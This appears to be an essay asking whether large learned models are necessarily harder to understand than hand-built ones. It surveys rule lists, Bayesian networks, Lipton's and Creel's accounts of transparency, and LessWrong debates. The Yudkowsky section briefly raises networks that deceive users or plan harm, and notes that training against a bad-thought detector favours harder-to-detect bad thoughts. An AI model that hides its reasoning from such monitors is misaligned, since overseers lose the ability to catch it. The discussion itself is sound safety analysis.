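# Is a high-dimensional learned model necessarily less comprehensible than a hand-built one?

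## What is being compared, and what counts as comprehensible

In computing, a model is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction or decision, such as a patient's risk of stroke given their medical history. People can write the procedure by hand or have an algorithm fit it to data. The large neural networks behind today's chatbots are fitted to data, and even their makers can explain only part of how the networks work. Many writers on AI safety have therefore preferred designs whose parts a person can read, such as rules, decision trees and small Bayesian networks. Others reply that anything with human-level knowledge of the world would be hard to understand, whatever it was made from.

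People write the rules, variables and structure of a *hand-built* model. An algorithm sets the contents of a *learned* model by fitting it to data, and the numbers adjusted in training are the model's *parameters*. A model is *high-dimensional* when it has very many inputs, variables or parameters that act together. "Comprehensible" is the hardest term to define, and it is easier to define with some example models to refer to.

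### Five small models

A **rule list** is a series of if-then statements that a reader goes down until one fits. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, give a complete model of survival on the Titanic in this form. If the passenger was an adult man, the probability of survival was 21%; otherwise, if in third class, 44%; otherwise, if in first class, 96%; for everybody else, 88%.

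A **decision tree** also asks questions, but each answer can lead to a different next question. Is the patient's blood pressure over 150? If so, ask whether she is over 75; if not, ask whether she smokes. Every route ends in a verdict. (A rule list is a very lopsided tree.)

A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) describes it as encoding the probabilistic relationships among the variables. The smallest useful network has a single arrow, such as one from flu to fever. Suppose 5% of patients have flu, 90% of those with flu have a fever, and 10% of the others do too. Then 4.5% of all patients have both flu and fever, and 9.5% have a fever without flu. In total, 14% have a fever, so a patient with a fever has flu with probability 4.5/14, or about 32%.

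A **linear model** multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A higher score means a higher risk. As Letham and colleagues describe it, a patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or similar event.

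A **neural network** chains many such sums together. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple curve or threshold, and the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University treat logistic regression, a linear model with its output squashed into the range from 0 to 1, as the simplest neural network, with nothing between input and output. Adding two units in between lets a network detect when exactly one of two inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1, which no single weighted sum can do. The first unit switches on if the sum of the inputs exceeds 0.5, the second if it exceeds 1.5, and the output switches on if the first unit is on and the second is off. This network is perfectly readable because the first unit means "at least one" and the second means "both".

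### Learned and neural are different distinctions

Trees and rules can be learned from data as well as written by people. An algorithm found the Titanic list above in passenger data. It first collected conditions that applied to enough passengers, then searched for a good ordering of a few of them, favoring short lists of short rules. Letham and colleagues used the same method on the records of 12,586 patients, with 4,148 factors to choose from, to produce an alternative to CHADS₂. Bayesian networks can also be built either way. Heckerman covers how to build them from an expert's prior knowledge and how to learn both their arrows and their probabilities from data.

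A transformer, the kind of network that underlies large language models, can also be built without training. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns short human-written programs into transformer weights. One of their programs computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the symbols so far were "x". The compiled network passes 14 numbers per position from layer to layer. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current symbol is an "x", and one holds the running fraction. Two of the network's four layers do nothing. We know what each number is for because the compiler put it there.

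Lindner and colleagues concede that such networks may not be realistic, though they hold that training could in principle arrive at the same weights. They also used gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, to compress a compiled model into fewer dimensions. The compressed model ran the same program, but some of the less important variables now shared dimensions with others. Because these are toy programs and the compression was deliberate, the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. It does show that we can infer rather little about whether a model is readable from the fact that it is a transformer.

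"Learned" also needs a distinction, because people use "the algorithm" for at least two procedures in a machine-learning system. The *learning algorithm* is the short, human-written procedure that turns data into a trained model. The other is the procedure the trained model then applies to a new case. This report calls that second procedure, together with the information the model holds, the *learned content*. Someone can understand the learning algorithm completely and know nothing about the learned content it produced.

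### What it takes to understand a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant by the term. He distinguished three senses of transparency.

*Simulatability* is the strictest criterion. It requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human minds are limited enough that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a model can be large even when each prediction takes few steps. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has 2²⁰ endpoints, just over a million. That is too many for anyone to hold in mind, but a person can still trace one patient through the tree in 20 steps.

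*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs, even if their arithmetic is simple. Lipton warns against taking even seemingly clear parameters at face value, because the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

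*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best answer. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee that training a deep network (one with many layers) would work on a new problem. He adds that humans are not transparent in any of these ways.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by his three senses. It also limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable, which implies that being a tree does not by itself make a model simulatable.

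The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency differently, into three kinds that apply to all software. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with that machine and that data. Many of her examples of failure involve no machine learning. Climate models accumulate so many unprincipled local fixes that their algorithm becomes hard to state. Scientists discovered coding errors in two standard cosmology packages only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the source code won't reveal it.

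Creel also has an objection to simulatability that I think of as decisive against its weakest form, though one should not overstate it.

Someone can follow a program from one input to one output without understanding the whole program. That route might be simple, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, while the rest of the program is hard to follow. Similarly, an observer who has a neural network's weights could trace every unit's response to a picture and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Creel counts this as a lack of functional transparency, because we know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm the network learned.

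A workable standard borrows from both writers. A model is *comprehensible* when people, with realistic time and tools, can say correctly what its parts do and predict how it will behave. This always depends on the reader and the purpose. A cardiologist can understand CHADS₂ at a glance, but most patients could not. Someone contesting a decision needs to follow only the steps that led to it, while an engineer looking for faults needs to follow every path the model can take.

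### A one-line formula with 10,000 inputs

Linear models have a reputation for being easy to understand, and CHADS₂ deserves it. Now suppose a hospital trains a linear model on 10,000 measurements per patient, many of which rise and fall together. The formula still fits on one line:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

Simulating the model by hand takes 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions for each prediction. At ten seconds for each pair, which is quick for pencil and paper, a prediction for one patient would take 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours of unbroken work. A short summary would leave out most of the evidence. If the evidence is spread evenly, the ten largest terms account for only 0.1% of it, and the top hundred for 1%. In an earlier essay, KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton asked whether naming a few prominent inputs could faithfully describe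 a model with a million of them.

Understanding the parts one at a time is no easier, because the inputs are correlated. For example, two nearly identical blood tests, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, might have a correlation of 0.999. One model could give them weights of 1 and 1, and another could give them weights of 3 and −1. The two models' outputs would differ by twice the gap between the test results. That difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09, roughly 4.5% of the outputs' own standard deviation of about 2. But a higher result on the second test would raise the predicted risk in the first model and lower it in the second. A small change in the training data could determine which of the two is fitted. With 10,000 inputs, there are almost 50 million pairs in which something like this could happen.

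Lipton's example in the KDnuggets essay is a diabetes model. One would expect sugar intake to get a positive weight, but once blood glucose is among the inputs, the weight shifts to the better predictor. The name "sugar intake" remains, but it is only a *label*, a human-readable name that the computation doesn't use, and the meaning of its weight depends on the other 9,999 weights.

The linear model still has an advantage over most networks. Raising an input by one unit, with everything else fixed, always changes the output by exactly that input's weight, though correlated inputs rarely stay fixed. The model also keeps its algorithmic transparency, since ordinary least-squares training has a single best answer as long as no input in the data is an exact combination of the others. But that transparency concerns only the learning algorithm. The one-line formula describes only the *architecture*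 (the kind of parts a model has and how they connect before any data arrives), while everything the model has learned about patients is in the weights.

### Three versions of the question

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave what is now a standard explanation of why machine learning is opaque. She attributed the opacity to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation" (quoted in Creel). The explanation does not depend on neurons, and it fits the 10,000-input linear model well. It leaves open whether the optimization or the high dimensionality causes the opacity. If optimization is the cause, people could avoid the problem by writing the model themselves, since they would choose parts that meant something to them. If high dimensionality is the cause, a hand-built model of the same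 size would have the same problem.

To find out, one has to decide which models to set side by side, and there are at least three ways of doing it.

One can compare models as people usually build them, such as a five-factor score and a network with billions of parameters. Most people have this comparison in mind, and it matters to anyone choosing between the two. But these models differ in size, in what they can do and in whether a person wrote them or they were learned from data, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference makes one less comprehensible than the other. We also cannot conclude that learned models are necessarily less comprehensible from how people currently build them.

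An *equal-size comparison* gives both models the same number of parts. Lipton wrote that a very high-dimensional linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network, which suggests a reason to hold size fixed. The models in his example differ in size as well as in kind, and the difference in size can outweigh the difference in kind. Counting parts is difficult, though, because it is not obvious that a rule with three conditions and a single weight in a network should each count as one part.

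An *equal-performance comparison* is between two models that do the task equally well, however large each has to be. Matching performance can make a simple kind of model harder to understand. The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a case in which linear models came close to recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, only when given heavily hand-engineered inputs. The weights then applied to quantities with no intuitive meaning, so the models were no longer decomposable. The KDnuggets essay makes a similar point about decision trees, which typically match other methods only when hundreds or thousands of them vote together. For some tasks, nobody may have a hand-built model that performs as well as the learned one, so this comparison can't be made.

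The answer may differ between these versions. Experiments on how well people understand rules, trees and networks bear mostly on the equal-size and equal-performance comparisons, while people who prefer readable designs usually have in mind models as they are built in practice. Two writers can therefore seem to contradict each other when they are answering different questions.

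## The case for choosing transparent designs

People who have to answer for a model's decisions have a practical reason to want a model they can read. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) imagine a bank whose machine-learning algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and of ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

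Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network makes the decisions it does about applicants. They describe a learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks as "much more transparent to programmer inspection". An auditor might discover that such a learner uses applicants' addresses and penalizes those who were born or used to live in poor areas.

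Suppose an auditor is reviewing a model that uses addresses to help decide which applicants to reject. In a decision tree, the address would appear in a question that the auditor could read. She could then look up who lives in the districts it mentions and count how many applicants the tree rejects because of it. In a network, hundreds of units would each combine the address with income, age and the other inputs. She could still resubmit the same applications with only the addresses changed, which works on any model, but she would first have to suspect that the addresses mattered.

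All the models in the example are learned, so it gives no reason to prefer hand-built ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe the network as "complicated" but don't specify the size of the tree. They cite a statistics textbook as evidence, not an experiment with auditors. Their claim is very plausible for a tree with 20 questions, but much less so for one with a million endpoints.

### What inspection adds to testing

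Luke Muehlhauser made a more general case in 2013, in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, which he ran at the time. He presented the case as a common view, not the field's consensus, and wanted to raise questions about it.

The case for transparent designs begins with the limits of testing. Testers learn how a system behaves only on the inputs they try, and they can rarely try more than a tiny fraction. A program with just 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

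When Muehlhauser announced the post on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a commenter gave the example of quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. It picks an item, puts everything smaller on one side and everything larger on the other, and does the same to each side. A random list of a million items takes a few tens of millions of comparisons. But someone who has read the code may be able to construct a list in which the chosen item is always the smallest one left. Each round then removes only one item, and the sort takes about 500 billion comparisons. A thousand random tests would almost certainly not include such a list.

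Another commenter called the example unfair, saying that serious testers don't rely on random inputs and would soon have caught the problem. That is probably true of quicksort, which has a well-known weakness. But the same commenter conceded that nobody knows how to test a novel, complex system properly from the outside, and an advanced AI would be such a system.

People who can see inside a system can test it and also attempt *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the system meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. The MIRI post lists flight control systems, pacemakers, compilers and operating system cores among the software engineers have at least partly verified. Chip makers have used formal verification too, especially after a division bug cost Intel $500 million.

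Logic-based AI systems are well suited to transparent design. Their knowledge consists of logical statements, usually written by hand, and the rules of the logic define what each statement means. A reviewer can check the statements for contradictions and trace which of them led to a conclusion. A neural network's behavior depends on many weights acting together, and a person can learn little from looking at any one of them.

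Unfortunately, Muehlhauser continues, the most powerful methods tend to be among the least transparent. He quotes Nusser (2009), who wrote that rule systems, trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually limited in how well they predict. Cynthia Rudin, one of Letham's co-authors, disputes that this trade-off is generally necessary. Muehlhauser argues that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, because a failure can kill people and often can't be undone. He concludes that we should "invest disproportionately in transparent AI methods", and in ways of making opaque methods more transparent, such as extracting rules from trained networks. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the computations a trained network carries out, is a more recent approach to the same task.

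A proof covers only what its specification says, and Muehlhauser quotes a warning from 1993 that a specification is only as good as its writer's ability to foresee the conditions and hazards the system will meet. For example, the bank's engineers could have correctly proved that the algorithm never reads an applicant's race, and it would still have rejected the black applicants. Proofs are also expensive. People often cite the project to formalize CICS, a large IBM business system, as a success for these methods, but engineers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the code.

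### Muehlhauser's own doubts

The MIRI post ends with three open questions, and I think they do more damage to the common view than its modest tone suggests.

A logical AI with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but Muehlhauser questions whether that would still hold with 100,000 of each. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs that might interact, while 100,000 form about 5 billion. A reviewer could still read any single rule but couldn't check every pair by hand. Muehlhauser adds that one can query the Bayesian network for its probabilities on a given topic, which may not be possible with the rules.

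LessWrong commenters disagreed about this advantage. One objected that it assumes the network has a node that means exactly what we mean by the topic, and that we know which node it is. With logical rules, we could at least prove that a term in the system matches our definition and then ask what follows from it. Another replied that Bayesian networks can answer many questions that don't correspond to any one node, such as how likely A is given B. The flu network, for example, has no node for "flu given fever", but we can still use it to calculate the answer, 32%. However, we could ask that question only because we knew which nodes stood for flu and fever, so the objection still applies.

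Muehlhauser also asks whether categories such as "logic-based system" and "Bayesian network" predict transparency, since either can express a probabilistic model. Three rules would reproduce the flu network: one for the chance of flu, one for the chance of fever with flu, and one for the chance of fever without it. Since the rules and the network contain the same information, it would be odd to call one transparent and the other opaque.

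He leaves open how much transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. In a footnote, he mentions Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear interface. Good tools could presumably help people understand an otherwise opaque model, which would narrow the gap in transparency between designs.

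In another footnote, Muehlhauser says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim about Bayesian networks, which he quotes, holds only up to a point. A network with hundreds of nodes that don't match human concepts isn't necessarily more transparent than a large neural network. This is a serious concession, because there is no particular reason for a learning algorithm to select variables that people have words for.

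Even familiar words can mislead. A commenter on *Transparency in safety-critical systems* argued that security reviewers do worse once they see the source code, because comments and function names prime them to believe that the code does what its author intended. For example, a programmer might extend a function to compute two more things, which it gets wrong 0.01% of the time, but keep its original name. The commenter's proposal to have separate teams test each other's programs with the source hidden goes too far, since nobody can prove anything about a program they can't see. But the worry about names is sound, and it applies equally to the "sugar intake" input in Lipton's diabetes model.

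### Restricting how a system is built

Some defenders of transparent designs focus less on what a system consists of than on how people make it. They argue that in any field, people make complex things secure by restricting how they build them, rather than by using whatever method works and trying to secure the result afterwards. A programmer who writes in a strict language, using patterns she knows how to reason about, can often prove her program secure fairly easily, but she will struggle to prove even minimal things about a compiled program she downloaded from a stranger. A trained network with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, is like the stranger's program in this respect. Methods that reliably produce safe systems may well exist, but it is much more doubtful that anyone can prove a finished network of this size safe.

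*Search versus design*, an essay that covers air conditioners and computer programs as well as machine learning and evolution, links trust in an artifact to understanding how it works. It argues that designed artifacts are easier to understand than those found by search. One reason is that a designer can explain why a part should work before she adds it, whereas a search keeps whatever scores well, and any explanation of the result comes afterwards.

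This argument accounts for unreadable programs better than the appeal to readable kinds of model does. In genetic programming, an algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines computer programs and keeps the most successful. The MIRI post quotes Mitchell (1998), who reported that the evolved programs are often very long, with many irrelevant pieces attached to a functional core, and that identifying this core by hand can be almost impossible. Yet these programs are made of the same sorts of instructions a person would use. Transformers are usually opaque, but those that Lindner and colleagues compiled from human-written code were readable. In both cases, the way the system was made is a better guide to its readability than its components are.

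Choosing a transparent design also answers an objection based on Rice's theorem, which says, roughly, that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. *Design, implement and verify*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that if this meant nobody could verify that an AI is safe, it would also rule out writing any useful software. Programmers who need a program that adds two numbers write one, and develop it along with their understanding of why it works, rather than trying to prove that an arbitrary program adds. The theorem may be less of an obstacle even for arbitrary machines. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes an earlier claim that it applies in general to traits such as being contained or moral.

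The most disputed part of the argument is an example from arithmetic. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved it despite enormous effort. Defenders of restricted construction say that a messy system could easily contain something like this, and that designers should use methods that never produce it.

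Mathematicians have proved that, for all sufficiently large n, at least n^0.84 of the whole numbers up to n reach 1 under the Collatz procedure, and computers have confirmed the Collatz conjecture for every starting number up to 2⁷¹. A program that accepts only 64-bit starting numbers would therefore always reach 1, as long as it has room for larger numbers along the way. Critics were right to object to the claim, in its first careless wording, that we can't prove anything about the procedure. Defenders replied that they had meant only the conjecture itself, which does remain open, and most of their argument still holds after the correction.

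The rules of the Collatz procedure fit in a sentence, and a child could follow them, yet nobody can prove that it always reaches 1. So readable parts are not enough to predict what a procedure will do. A restriction that excludes the bad behavior in advance helps. If the programmer limits the loop to 10,000 rounds, it is certain to stop. Many neural networks are also certain to stop, because their fixed number of layers means a fixed number of steps. But training gives no known guarantee about more important matters, such as whether the network will deceive its users, and a restricted method of construction would have to supply one.

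More seriously, the argument doesn't show that anyone can build a capable AI this way. *Constructability* proposes that people could soon have a general AI written in plain code. They would check the whole codebase before running it, remove dangerous skills such as fighting humans, and allow no learning afterwards. *Constructability* cites earlier successes with plain code, including chess engines, the autopilot for the Moon landings, early face detectors and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. These are weak evidence because they all did fairly narrow jobs, and Watson and the best-known early face detectors relied partly on weights fitted to data.

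Attempts to design general AI directly did not always produce tidy systems. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* describes OpenCog, one of the few such designs then open to study, as a big, messy system whose parts might interact in unanticipated ways.

### What Yudkowsky would have preferred

The phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" comes from Yudkowsky, who writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that we have no idea what is going on inside them. His concern there is the system's plans. He writes that graphs of where a transformer directs its attention don't help if we need to know whether it was planning to kill us. People often read the phrase as a complaint that nobody can look up what a neural network knows, but he doesn't ask for a readable list of everything it has learned.

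Yudkowsky's chapter with Bostrom suggests that he wanted to be able to read an AI's goal from its design. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not predict its individual moves, or it would have played no better than they did. But they were justified in expecting its moves to lead towards a win, because they knew what it was searching for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hope that people might similarly inspect a general AI's design and verify that it was searching for solutions we would call ethical, even if they couldn't predict which solution it would find. MIRI's early plan, when it was still the Singularity Institute, was to work out the theory first and then implement it safely, which fits this hope. Designs that come with proofs about their goals belong to the same tradition.

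In 2022 Yudkowsky still thought that simple methods existed. He said that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence (one far more capable than humans that does not turn on them) in six months, using simple ideas that work robustly. He compared the missing ideas to a change in the function that each unit in a neural network applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated S-shaped curve that made deep networks hard to train. Its replacement, max(x, 0), leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and it worked much better. This change simplified the method but left the network with just as many learned weights, so the simplicity Yudkowsky hoped for could coexist with learned content that nobody could read in full.

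Eliezer Yudkowsky is pessimistic about making networks transparent after training. He argues that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill us doesn't tell us how to build a stronger one that isn't. He also argues that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* quotes his prediction that the work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, would probably achieve "far too little far too late". These concerns favor building transparency in from the start.

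One item in *AGI Ruin* weighs against this case. Yudkowsky writes that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, partly because the matrices are opaque, but also because the thinking behind them is very likely so alien that it wouldn't translate into human thinking even if we could see it. If he is right, a Bayesian network that had learned the same concepts would be just as alien, even with each concept drawn as a node. Muehlhauser's footnote about nodes without human meanings describes the same problem, which a more readable architecture does not solve.

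## The case that the difficulty lies in what is learned, not in the architecture

Several writers on LessWrong have turned such doubts about transparent designs into a general argument. It has four premises:

1. A system that is as competent as a person across the whole range of human activity needs a vast store of particular knowledge.
2. People can't write that much down by hand, so a learning algorithm has to find it in data.
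3. A learning algorithm doesn't attach human-readable names to the parts of what it finds.
4. A vast collection of unnamed parts is hard to understand, whatever kind of parts they are.

If all four are true, any system with human-level competence will be hard to understand, and building it from Bayesian networks or logical rules won't help much.

### Tires are usually black

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a dilemma in 2025 that supports the claims about quantity and learning. Puzzled by Yudkowsky's complaint about inscrutable matrices, he asked whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would appear in the source code of the AI Yudkowsky would have preferred.

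Suppose it would. Then the programmers must also write that there are many types of tire, that some aren't black, that muddy ones stop looking black, and so on for everything else in the world. The code would become so long that nobody could take it in, even though people had written every line. (Byrnes points to the fate of Cyc, a long-running attempt to do this.)

If the code doesn't itself state that tires are usually black, it must define a learning algorithm that works this out. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky still calls GPT-3 inscrutable. Byrnes imagines replacing GPT-3's 175 billion numbers with 175 billion arrows in an unlabeled causal diagram. The diagram would show, for example, that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034, which is no easier to understand than the original numbers.

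A much smaller model would be easier to read, but Byrnes doubts that one could hold enough knowledge. He notes that an average adult knows 20,000 words. A model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine for each word. For the word "tire", those few parameters would have to encode all the model's information about tires, including how they relate to mud.

People have written some very large models by hand, though. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) cited the Unity game engine (which models the physical world), Pixar's RenderMan (light) and GLEAMviz (the spread of epidemics). Perhaps no one person fully understands any of them, but the commenter considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models. Byrnes replied that a model simple enough to interpret can be useful but not sufficient for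 human-level AI.

Byrnes's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Light, colliding objects and epidemics follow fairly general laws, so a manageable number of equations covers an endless number of cases. But Byrnes notes that a general system must also know things like that it is gauche to wear white after Labor Day, or that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is worth trying on a certain type of math problem, and no short law produces such facts. The dilemma doesn't apply to a narrow job such as estimating stroke risk, because doctors can write down a usable model.

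The dilemma also leaves open a hopeful possibility. A defender of Yudkowsky's view suggested that a learning algorithm might have stored its concepts in a known format, with each concept serving a known function. Even with a billion concepts, people would then know what kind of thing they were looking at.

### The sprinkler network without its names

Wentworth's post is about how useful the names in a model are. His example is a small network like those in the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his causal diagrams. In it, the season affects whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains. The sprinkler or rain can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

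Suppose the network represents a spring in which the sprinkler runs on 30% of days and it rains on 20%, independently, and either is enough to wet the sidewalk. The sidewalk is then wet on 44% of days. If we see that it is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.20/0.44, or about 45%. If we then learn the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

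Wentworth replaces the names with random strings. If the sprinkler is "qx7", rain is "m2v" and the wet sidewalk is "t9k", the probability of m2v is 45% given t9k, and 20% given both t9k and qx7. The computer does the same arithmetic as before, because it never used the names, but a reader can no longer tell that the network is about the weather. It might be about Wentworth's sleep, for which he uses the same diagram. The season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. If m2v meant "skipped exercise" and t9k meant "slept badly", all the figures could stay the same.

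A name is therefore evidence of what the programmer had in mind. What the node represents depends on how its value varies with things in the world. Suppose the "rain" node takes its value from a moisture sensor on the lawn. The sprinkler also sets off the sensor, so "wet lawn" would be a better name. Finding the mistake requires comparing the node's value with the weather, on days with the sprinkler and days without it. A researcher who suspects that a neuron detects trees has to do the same kind of check, testing whether it responds to trees and not to other things. Wentworth concludes that the problem is basically identical for both kinds of model. He suggests that we are lucky neural networks are winning, since they have no decorative names to make us think we understand them.

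Some commenters replied that the names in a hand-built model are tied to measurements, since the engineer who creates a "rain" node also decides which measurement feeds it, and that data usually arrives already labeled. This is true of inputs, but a neural network trained on a hospital's records has the same labeled inputs as a Bayesian network trained on them. The difficulty lies in the intermediate variables, which a learning algorithm creates without names in either case.

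Wentworth extended his argument to large hand-written programs, whose variables also drift from what they supposedly represent, causing many ordinary bugs. But he added that the problem is "much more severe, controlling for system size" when an algorithm generates the system. This is a big concession, because it means a hand-built model is easier to understand than a learned one of the same size. When a critic said it contradicted his title, Wentworth answered that a fair comparison is between systems that solve the same problems, and that nobody can hand-code the structure for the problems deep learning solves. Another commenter thought Wentworth was attacking the wrong word in "deep learning is uninterpretable", and that "learning" is the word that makes the claim true.

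Wentworth's account of interpretability is also a little narrow, because he equates it with connecting a model's internal parts to things outside the model. Someone could understand what a part does without knowing what it represents. As one commenter noted, they might recognize that it carries out a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, without knowing what the signal is about. They could then replace that part with a standard library routine, and the model would work as before.

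### Five parts against five thousand

Byrnes agreed with Wentworth about names but thought his title was too strong. In probabilistic programming, people write models as programs that include random choices. Suppose such a program needs M unlabeled parameters to solve a problem, and deep learning needs N. Byrnes found it generally plausible that M is smaller than N, perhaps far smaller. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to understand, but if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, people can't understand either model.

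At one parameter a second, a person could read 5 parameters in five seconds and 5,000 in under an hour and a half. A trillion would take about 32,000 years, and a quadrillion about 32 million. The larger number is a thousand times the smaller in both cases, so making a model a thousand times smaller helps a great deal if it becomes small enough for a person to read, and very little otherwise. Byrnes suggested "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" as a more defensible title.

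Another commenter doubted that M would usually be much smaller. Probabilistic programs flexible enough to fit complicated data should need about as many parameters as neural networks, except when scientists understand a process well enough to rule out most possible models in advance, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model extracts everything there is to find. Neither exception applies to predicting what people will write next.

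A researcher who works on probabilistic programming was more optimistic about algorithms that learn by searching for programs, because people usually design the space of programs so that the building blocks mean something to them, and language models might supply informative variable names. The usual example in the discussion was a program-learning model of handwritten characters by Lake and colleagues. Byrnes accepted that such a model is readable, but he expected a model of the whole world to be perhaps a billion times more complicated. He asked how anyone would automatically put English names on the intuitions that the physicist Ed Witten uses when thinking about math. He agreed that a deep network would be even worse, but he objected to his opponents treating "better than a deep network" as good news, when he thought both approaches would run into serious problems.

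### Matching transformers at predicting text

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023), by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, uses this argument to predict, with high confidence, that any machine-learning model that matches transformers on *perplexity* will also be very difficult to interpret at first. Researchers use perplexity to measure how uncertain a language model is about the next word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

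1a3orn argues that models form representations that suit their subject. Networks trained on images build detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. But text can be about anything, real, possible or impossible, so a good predictor of text has to represent all of that, whatever its architecture. 1a3orn also thinks that general intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple connected units, as in brains. Among such systems, matrices are comparatively easy to study, because researchers can read every weight from a file and the units compute in step. Systems whose neurons fire at different times, or whose weights are stored in physical devices, would be harder to study.

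A single counterexample would refute this prediction, but none of the discussions produced one. The closest was Deep3, a system that a program-synthesis researcher said could match the best character-level language models of its day. The researcher didn't know whether such approaches had kept up with the largest networks. The questioner suspected that a decision tree approximating GPT-3 would let people trace any one decision, but not predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. Creel's objection to simulatability applies here too. The lack of a counterexample isn't strong evidence for the prediction, because if no rival model predicts text as well as the largest networks, nobody can have found out how hard one would be to read.

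One critic thought it extremely likely that some possible model is simpler than GPT-4 and predicts text as well. Such a model may well exist, but someone would have to find it. 1a3orn gave the example of a network whose units use the max(x, 0) function. It appears that one can convert any such network into a decision tree that behaves identically, though the tree may be enormous. An algorithm that learns trees directly might still not find that tree in any practical amount of time.

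Another critic saw a contradiction in hoping that researchers will interpret networks while denying that readable alternatives exist. If researchers can recover a clear algorithm from the weights, then one exists, and people might have designed it directly. Wishing for a readable system is therefore coherent, though people might not have been able to write one without first seeing what the network had learned.

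Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, considers a human-level AI that deep learning has optimized only for capability. Wei Dai guesses that translating it into pseudocode, an informal kind of program meant for people to read, would reveal "so many modules with so many interactions between them" that no team of humans could understand it. On this view, the main difficulty would remain even if every matrix were removed. But the guess is about systems optimized *only* for capability. A researcher who hopes to make networks transparent replied that training might be able to push them towards simpler forms, and that hardly anyone had tried.

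### What networks add

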